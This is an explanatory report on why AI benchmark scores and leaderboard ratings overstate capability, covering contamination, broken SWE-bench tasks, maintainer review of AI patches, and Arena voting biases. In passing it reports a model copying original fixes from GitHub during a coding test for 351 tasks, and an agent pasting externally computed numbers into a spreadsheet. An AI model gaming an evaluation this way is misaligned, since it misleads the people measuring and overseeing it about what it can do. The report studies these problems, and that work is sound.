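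Changing a benchmark's tasks slightly can reveal training towards the test. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from a coding benchmark called DeepSWE. In the GAIR researchers' own runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% of the original tasks and 68% of the changed ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 76% to 62%. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. Leaked solutions are therefore less likely than on older coding tests, so training on similar tasks is a more plausible explanation for the drops.

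But the changed tasks may also be harder. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested clean models, which had not trained on the test in question. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, these models scored about 21 percentage points lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract a clean model's drop before they attribute anything to contamination. The comparison of Kimi and DeepSeek had no clean model, so researchers can't tell how much of the drops came from harder tasks.

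### Choosing versions and settings

Developers produce many versions of a model during training and choose one to release. Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.5 system card that some versions did better in biology and related fields, and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. A developer that chooses by benchmark scores will favour versions that suit those benchmarks.

Choosing the version with the highest test score also favours lucky versions. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each takes a test with a standard error of three points. On average, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above the versions' true level. Testing the chosen version on new tasks of the same kind would reveal this, because its luck would not carry over. Developers have also tested private variants on the voting site LMArena.

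After choosing a version of a model, a developer can also choose how to test it and which results to publish. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a score of 33% on that coding benchmark for DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to use the tools in their harness, so their score may be too low for someone with a better harness, and DeepSeek's higher score is not necessarily misleading.

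Scores can also differ when the settings match. On FinanceAgent, a test of tasks for junior financial analysts, Anthropic measured Opus 4.5 at 61%, while the benchmark's owner, Vals AI, measured it at 55%. Anthropic published both figures. Readers can detect selective reporting only if someone outside the company tests every model in the same way and publishes all the results.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

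SWE-bench Verified shows how leaks and faulty tasks can combine. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a bug that programmers fixed in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model sees the bug report and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. Many of the original fixes had been public for years, so a developer that trains on open-source code can hardly avoid including them. In June 2025, Brand and Denain rated the risk of contamination as high but estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty.

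OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reached a harsher conclusion the following February. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks (about 82), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details a correct fix did not need. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name would fail.

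If no model could pass those 82 tasks by skill alone, the highest possible score without inside knowledge would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Such faults also give models a bigger advantage from leaked answers. A skilled model can pass a fair task without having seen the answer, but it may need to remember the original fix to pass a task with an unstated requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter introduced in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description did not explicitly ask for it.

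OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Leaks therefore affected models from three competing American companies. OpenAI gave examples but no overall share of contaminated tasks, so the audit does not show whether one company's models benefited more than another's.

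*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect on scores by removing the tasks it identified as contaminated. The success rates of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified then fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, enough to turn a score of 70% into 62%. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, the relative drop reached 55.9%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the contaminated tasks were easier to begin with.

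OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew that advice later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated check flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents and a human researcher examined these and judged 200 broken, or 27% of the benchmark. A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It told developers to examine results on the benchmark carefully and called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models.

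This second audit looked for faulty tasks rather than leaks. The faults could lower scores, because overly strict tests fail correct work, or raise them, because weak tests pass incomplete work.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in retiring SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic had reported the leading score, 80.9% for Opus 4.5. But OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Pro has support from Scale AI, which created that benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks (66%) for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a joint project of Scale AI and Reflection AI. Their count is higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files. To check each rewritten instruction, they had an engineer who had never seen the original task solve it from the new text alone.

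Dan and colleagues also found a leak that did not involve training. During the test, one leading model looked up the original fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub and copied them for 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

### What private test sets can and cannot do

A private test set prevents the simplest kind of leak, because unpublished text cannot end up in data from the web. Anthropic's correction to its system card for Opus 4.5 shows why this matters. Anthropic first stated that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, and charted the model's scores on the public test set. It had in fact trained on puzzles from both sets. The corrected card charted scores from a semi-private set, on which the model had not trained.

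Opus 4.5 scored 80% on that set. This is much better evidence that the model could solve new puzzles than a score on the public test set would have been. But practice on public puzzles of the same kind may still have helped, even though the test puzzles were withheld. The model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, for which it had no specific training. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder, so the gap between the two scores does not show how much the practice helped.

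Private tasks may not stay private either. Testing a closed model requires sending the tasks to the developer's servers, where the developer could store them. Outsiders cannot verify a developer's promise not to train on them. Testers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines. *League of LLMs* (2025) notes that hidden tasks may also come from public material, and that the risk of a leak remains as long as the set stays the same. Replacing old tasks with new ones helps, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that recent publication does not by itself make a test set clean.

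Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Because OpenAI could read the public SWE-bench Pro tasks, it was able to discover that about 30% of them were broken. If a private benchmark had the same share of broken tasks, outsiders would probably never know. This risk applies to the Artificial Analysis index, which now relies mostly on withheld tasks or answers. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that developers still have the same incentive with closed benchmarks to try many versions in private and disclose only the good results.

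### Inflated scores and the order of models

Defenders of the rankings can reply that benchmark design has improved, and that good results across a broad range of tasks are hard to fake. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index switched from SWE-bench Pro to DeepSWE. This replaced tasks from public project histories with ones designed to limit contamination. Dan and colleagues now block internet access during the test. A model that does well on programming, physics and office work, including tasks its developer has never seen, is probably capable.

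The breadth of an index is a good reason to doubt that a single leak explains a high rank. It is less useful for ruling out training on similar tasks, because a wealthy developer can produce practice material for every test in the index. Breadth also doesn't protect older public tests. ERNIE reproduced questions on programming, mathematics, science and common sense, so contaminated training data can inflate scores in many subjects at once.

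Inflated scores can leave rankings intact if all models benefit equally. Xiao and Cheng tested this on 47 publicly released models and four older benchmarks. They ranked the models once on the original questions and once on paraphrases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. No model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when they used newly written questions instead of paraphrases.

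The method can detect leaks. Xiao and Cheng also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On average, this training raised accuracy on the original questions by about 19 percentage points more than on the paraphrases. In a GSM8K ranking that included these models, switching to paraphrased questions lowered one of them by 17 places and another by 10.

These results are good evidence that leaks rarely changed the broad order of that generation of models, which included Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. They are weaker evidence about training on similar tasks, which could raise scores on both the original and the new questions. As a counterexample, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that scores fell and the rankings changed when researchers rebuilt MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with strict checks against contamination.

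As with Zhu's rankings, such a high correlation could hide changes among the leaders. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 99.1%, a difference of about two tasks out of 642.

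## What pass-or-fail grading misses in finished work

Even on a benchmark with no leaks or faulty tasks, a score of 99% means only that 99% of a model's code changes passed the tests. People usually want a change they can keep, which is a higher standard. Maintainers of open-source projects apply that standard when they decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project. Researchers can compare the two standards by asking maintainers to review changes that have already passed the tests.

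### How tests mark a code change

To choose the hidden tests for SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks, the creators run a project's tests on the code before and after the programmers' original fix. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of test by their results:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they check that the bug is gone. Every task has at least one.
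- Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions, so they check that a change does not break anything that used to work.

After the model finishes, the grader applies its change to the old code and runs both kinds of test. The model gets credit only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix therefore scores no better than an empty answer.

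In the earlier example of an online shop that charges the wrong tax on discounted orders, a fail-to-pass test might place a $100 order with a $20 discount and expect tax on $80. A pass-to-pass test might place an order without a discount. The special case on the checkout page passes both tests, and so does the corrected shared function. If the refund page also uses the faulty function, the special case leaves refunds wrong, but the grader cannot detect this without a test for refunds.

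SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developer changed as part of the fix, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). These files may not cover everything a new patch affects. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, a patch passed although the program failed to raise an error when it should have. The overly strict tests that OpenAI found in its audits have a related cause. Developers write tests to check their own fix, not to define every acceptable solution.

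### What reviewers check

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, first compared tests with human review in a small study. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff read 15 of the model's changes, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

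| Problem | Share of the 4 changes that passed | Share of the 11 changes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or wordy code | 50% | 64% |

Passing the tests was associated with working code but had little to do with the other four problems. The first column covers only four changes, so each one counts for 25 percentage points and the exact figures mean little. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a passing change ready to merge, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. Both projects are large and mature, with high standards for tests and documentation, so a small private project might have accepted some of the changes.

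Reviewers also ask whether a change should be made. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes changes to the database software Apache DataFusion that are "correct" but solve the wrong problem, solve a problem nobody has, or treat a symptom rather than its cause. If someone has already fixed a reported bug, the right response is to change nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model leaves the code alone and how often it passes the tests.

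Some of what reviewers want lies outside the code. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Most did not reject AI-written changes on principle. The effort they would put into a review depended on whether the change had a limited scope and a rationale grounded in the project, and whether someone would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. A model working alone in a benchmark has no opportunity to answer reviewers' questions or maintain the code.

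### METR's study with project maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* ("PR" is short for pull request, a proposed change). This time the reviewers were four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had passed 265 of them, and METR used the 31 failures to check whether the tests had rejected good work.

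METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. This matters because some maintainers react to the mere suspicion of AI. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) found that most maintainers gave no reason for closing pull requests they identified as AI slop, and that the reasons others gave ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". METR concedes that its reviewers may still have recognised an AI's style.

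The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or asked for revisions. They could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. The review was easier to pass than a real one because METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which the models had not been told to write.

Reviewers disagree with one another, and a strict one may turn down perfectly good work. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being ready on average, so many of these rejections probably concerned details. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline. For a model with 34% of its changes accepted, the calculation is:

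adjusted acceptance rate = 34% / 68% = 50%

The test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 2.7 points) and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had its work accepted on about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment. By this calculation, maintainers would reject about 42% of the changes that passed, even after allowing for their strictness towards human work. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

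The baseline rests on only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's small standard error does not include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some human fixes from their own projects and accepted them more readily, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse than they were.

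METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked 31 failed changes, covering 27 bugs, and found one bug for which the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that such cases may be more common, which would make the real gap smaller.

### How the reasons differed by model

METR sorted the rejections by their most serious problem. Some changes did not properly fix the bug, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had far more changes accepted, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not properly fix the bug. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the additional passing changes contained working but badly written code, so its acceptance rate hardly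 rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

These differences can change how the models rank. METR also expressed its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
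|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. A programmer who preferred Opus 4 to GPT-5 in 2025, despite their nearly equal scores, may have noticed the same thing these maintainers did. However, METR had to extrapolate these estimates because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths. METR considers only the large overall difference between the two columns robust, so the order in the last column is only suggestive.

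### What the study leaves open

The models had one attempt at each task and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study was therefore comparing the models' first drafts with 47 finished human changes. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. It also tested only one harness, and a product such as Claude Code might have produced better changes.

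The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the high figure could come from the project or from the reviewer.

METR also examined whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates was growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study is good evidence that tests overstated how much work was ready to merge, but very weak evidence that the problem was getting worse.

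### Evidence from newer models

METR's *Notes* list its smaller studies up to mid-November 2026 and include no repeat of the maintainer study. The newest model in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Several other studies cover later models, but none combines blinded maintainers with a human baseline.

*PatchBench* (2026), one of the two studies here on repairs of security flaws, compares ordinary tests with a stricter standard that also requires the program's output state and the results from an error-detection tool to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, passed the ordinary tests on 89.7% of tasks and met the full standard on 70.9%. All eleven systems in the study scored between 14 and 19 percentage points lower on the full standard, and their order barely changed. The ordinary tests therefore overstated how often the repairs worked but were still a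 good guide to which system was better. The stricter standard only measures correctness, though, so it could not have revealed differences in code quality like those between GPT-5 and Claude.

*SecProbe* (2026) found a smaller gap. Of 100 repairs that had passed the tests, experts judged 8 to be incomplete. But they reviewed only repairs on which two other judges had strongly disagreed, so they may have missed other incomplete repairs.

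*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents with 5,044 human changes from the same projects and period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of task, which could explain some of the difference. The agent that made the change also wrote about 70% of the fixes, so many of the mistakes may have taken people little time to fix. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on long series of changes to the same code and found that they struggled to maintain its quality and avoid breaking working features.

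Maintainers also miss things that a measurement would catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents tried to make a program faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 17 of the 28 cases with accompanying tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show whether the change worked. A maintainer's approval is therefore an imperfect standard too, especially for qualities that are hard to see by reading the code.

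AI models show signs of progress on the weaknesses that METR found in 2025. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) reports critical flaws in 10.3% of the tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models wrote for one project, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.6 and later models. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of the changes people send him involve AI. He writes that fixes have gone from plainly wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark" over the past year.

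Lamb, writing less than two weeks later, still sees many changes that miss the point. Both descriptions can be true, because maintainers see the combined work of a person and a model. Lamb believes that most of the new contributors to his project gave an agent a short prompt and barely checked the result. One account opened 12 proposed changes in under three hours.

### Spreadsheets with the right answers

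Outside software, too, a document can contain the correct answer without being usable. Financial analysts build spreadsheets that managers and clients check, change and reuse. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways to calculate a company's expenses. One does the whole calculation in a single long formula, and the other shows the intermediate amounts in separate cells. Both give the same number, but only the second is acceptable in professional work, because a busy manager can check it.

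A grader that compared only the final values would have passed two flawed attempts by AI agents. In one, the agent added up the wrong four quarters but got the expected figure by accident, because the quarterly amounts were so similar. In the other, the agent calculated more than 1,000 rows of correct results outside the spreadsheet and pasted them in as plain numbers.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), the second version of the benchmark, tested about 20 agents running newer models on building 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. To pass, a spreadsheet had to answer every question correctly and meet all but a very few of up to 125 other criteria, such as stating units and keeping assumptions in one place. The agents received a style guide like those firms give their staff. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

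One task called for a daily financial model of a company over ten years and answers to 130 questions about the results. Only Claude Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 correctly. Its spreadsheet still failed because Claude had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period, so a user who wanted a later start would have to edit it by hand, and because large changes to key inputs caused errors.

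However, much of the low pass rate comes from wrong answers. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the most accurate agent got all the answers right only 59% of the time. Among the stronger models, the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the attempts with wrong answers came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement, such as leaving an agreed credit line unused when a company had debts to repay. For the other agents, the figure was 52%, and nearly all the rest were errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. The stronger models had largely stopped making construction errors.

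When Poeltl and colleagues ran the same model in different commercial products, its numerical accuracy stayed about the same but its pass rate changed a great deal. The choice of product affected usability more than accuracy, so a test of answers alone would have given those products nearly equal scores.

Most of these criteria require an AI judge, which agreed with human experts on 96.4% of 1,152 verdicts. It missed 11% of the violations the experts found, so the 16% probably slightly overstates the agents' performance. But the benchmark has no human baseline. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human work they saw, and experienced analysts might also fail many of these spreadsheet tasks when judged on so many criteria.

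### Proofs that are correct but not accepted

Formal mathematics judges correctness and quality separately. A computer can check proofs written in the language Lean line by line, so an accepted proof is correct. Reviewers for Mathlib, the main shared library of such proofs, then decide whether to include a proof. According to *ProofJudge* (2026), they consider its names and structure, whether it states its results generally enough, and above all whether other people can reuse its parts.

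*MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,506 machine-checked proofs. The researchers submitted only six to Mathlib to avoid burdening volunteer reviewers, so six out of 1,506 is not an acceptance rate. They tidied the names and style of those six by hand first, which shows that they considered a correct proof unfinished.

Some of what reviewers want is only house style. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) found that OpenAI's proofs were longer than Mathlib's and left more assumptions unused. But Mathlib's community shortens and rewrites proofs before accepting them, so a comparison with Mathlib partly measures how well a proof follows the library's conventions. *Lean Census* (2026) found that one-off proofs by Mathlib's community resemble AI-generated ones in structure, though not in how they organise and reuse definitions. METR's results are similarly ambiguous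 because its "code quality" category combined hard-to-maintain code with code that merely ignored a project's conventions.

AI agents are not yet good at making these judgements. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, collected versions of proposed changes to Mathlib that had all passed the automatic build checks. Mathlib accepted some of these versions, and the others were later revised or never merged. Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the accepted versions but also about 83% of the rest. Some changes may have gone unmerged for other reasons, such as an author losing interest, but excluding the unmerged changes made almost no difference to the results. Mathlib's reviewers have not tried the exercise with the same limited information, so it is unclear how much better they would do.

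## What public votes reward

Expert review is slow, which is why METR's study covered only 296 code changes. Arena, formerly LMArena, collects quicker judgements from far more people. By 22 November 2026, its chat leaderboard had 9.2 million votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). The votes record which answers visitors like. Whether an expert would agree depends on what the visitors ask and how much of the answer they can check.

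### From votes to ratings

Arena reveals the names of the two models as soon as a visitor has voted. Only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. It resembles the Elo system used in chess, but estimates all the ratings together instead of updating them after each contest. On the usual scale, if R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the formula is:

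probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared by their ratings even if they were never matched directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C equally often, A's rating is 200 points above C's, which implies that A would beat C 76% of the time. This method greatly reduces the number of contests needed, but it assumes that one scale can describe everybody's preferences.

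Leading models are now very close on that scale. These are some of the ratings for 16–22 November 2026, from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's results:

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
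| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points. The formula gives Carbon's answer about a 53% chance of being chosen over Fable's (1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) = 1 / 1.87). Given the margins of error, the true figure is probably between 52% and 55%.

Ranks exaggerate such small differences. Compared with the previous table in 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 24th to 29th that week, although its rating dropped by only three points. Arena therefore also publishes a "rank spread", the range of ranks that a model's margin of error allows. It calculates a model's best possible rank by counting the models with intervals entirely above its own. Only Carbon and Argon have intervals entirely above Fable 5.2's, so Fable 5.2 could be as high as third, but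 it could also be fifteenth or lower.

Arena's order is quite unlike that of the Artificial Analysis index, where Fable 5.2 is first. GPT-6 Astra was second on that index in October, but no OpenAI model is in Arena's top 15. Fable 5.2 also has the same Arena rating as Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February. Either nine months of development made little difference to everyday chat, or visitors did not notice or value the difference.

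### What voters can judge

Arena describes its voters as students, enthusiasts, developers, researchers and everyday users, and says it wants more than "just expert opinion". Most of their requests are not very demanding. When Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). About a third met an older, looser standard for hard prompts.

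Several leading models may answer an easy request equally correctly, so voters have to choose by style. When a request is hard, voters may be unable to tell which answer is correct. Wu and Aji (2025) studied this problem in *Style Over Substance*, using machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws. They compared ratings by crowd workers, experts and language models, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

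Wu and Aji then had the judges rate several qualities separately rather than give one overall verdict. This clearly improved the language models' judgements, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. The workers may well have missed the errors, since a separate accuracy rating should have helped if they had noticed them but given them too little weight. Arena's visitors could do better, because they choose their own questions and sometimes know the answers.

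Win rates also vary with tone. Arena had a language model classify the tone of chatbot answers and compared how often each tone won. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same advantage as a 100-point lead. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. The more cheerful models may also have given better answers, so these figures do not prove that cheerfulness wins votes. They also do not measure flattery or whether a model agreed with the visitor.

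Other influences clearly have nothing to do with quality. In March 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary one-to-one chats into contests partway through. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases.

Vote-based rankings can also conflict. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. In September 2025, that leaderboard ranked GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. On Arena's current list, Claude Opus 4.1 is 34 places above GPT-5 Chat. The two sites have different users and make different adjustments, and either difference could explain the reversal.

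### Correcting for style

Arena's main correction for appearance is called style control. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced it in response to users who asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than their experience suggested.

The method adds four measurements of each pair of answers to the Bradley–Terry model: the difference in length and the differences in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. In place of ratings alone, the equation becomes:

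log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (effect of length × difference in length) + three similar terms for formatting

The same model writes long answers in some contests and short ones in others, so the procedure can estimate how much length helps when the models stay the same. It then attributes that part of a model's success to length instead of strength. LMSYS measures each difference relative to the two answers' total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

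Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients refer to differences of one standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer was longer by that amount would beat an equally strong model about 56% of the time. That advantage equals 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. The effect may have changed since 2024.

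The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The correction therefore supported the users who had complained about Claude's rank. GPT-4o mini was ten places above Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model, before the correction and one place below it afterwards. Their order also reversed on hard prompts.

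But style control can remove too much or too little. LMSYS acknowledges that a long answer may win because it explains the reasoning, in which case the correction penalises a real strength. Style control also cannot correct for anything outside the four measurements. When Arena later added emojis and tone to the controls, Grok-3 and a version of Meta's Llama 4 fell further, while Claude 3.7 rose. None of these adjustments corrects for factual errors that voters miss.

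### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That rating put the experimental version in second place, but it was not the model that people could download.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers noticed large differences between the experimental version on LMArena and the model available elsewhere. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

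LMArena then tested the public version, which came 32nd. Style control had lowered the customised experimental version only from second to fifth, so it had removed very little of that version's advantage. Many ratings were close together, so the fall in rank exaggerates the difference between the two versions, but a reader who trusted the style-controlled ranking would still have badly overestimated the public model.

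The public model was not especially weak by other measures. Artificial Analysis placed it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at release on the institute's capability index. Meta denied training on test sets. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

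### Testing many variants in private

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. It found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they had started investigating after one of those models appeared in unusually few contests.

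As with benchmark scores, choosing the highest of several ratings favours lucky variants. Two variants are enough to show why. If they are equally good and get the ratings a and b, which differ only by chance, the higher of the two is:

max(a, b) = (a + b) / 2 + |a − b| / 2

A developer that tests two equally strong variants of a model and publishes only the higher rating will overstate the model's strength on average, even though each rating is unbiased by itself. The higher rating equals the average of the two ratings plus half the difference between them. The expected value of that average is the variants' true rating, and the added half is positive whenever the two ratings differ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected overstatement is about 0.6 standard errors for two variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

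A rating based on about 4,000 votes has a margin of error of roughly ±10 points, or a standard error of five. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would therefore be rated about ten points too high. In November 2026, ten extra points would have moved Fable 5.2 from seventh place to a tie for third.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can discard its lower scores benefits from such noise.

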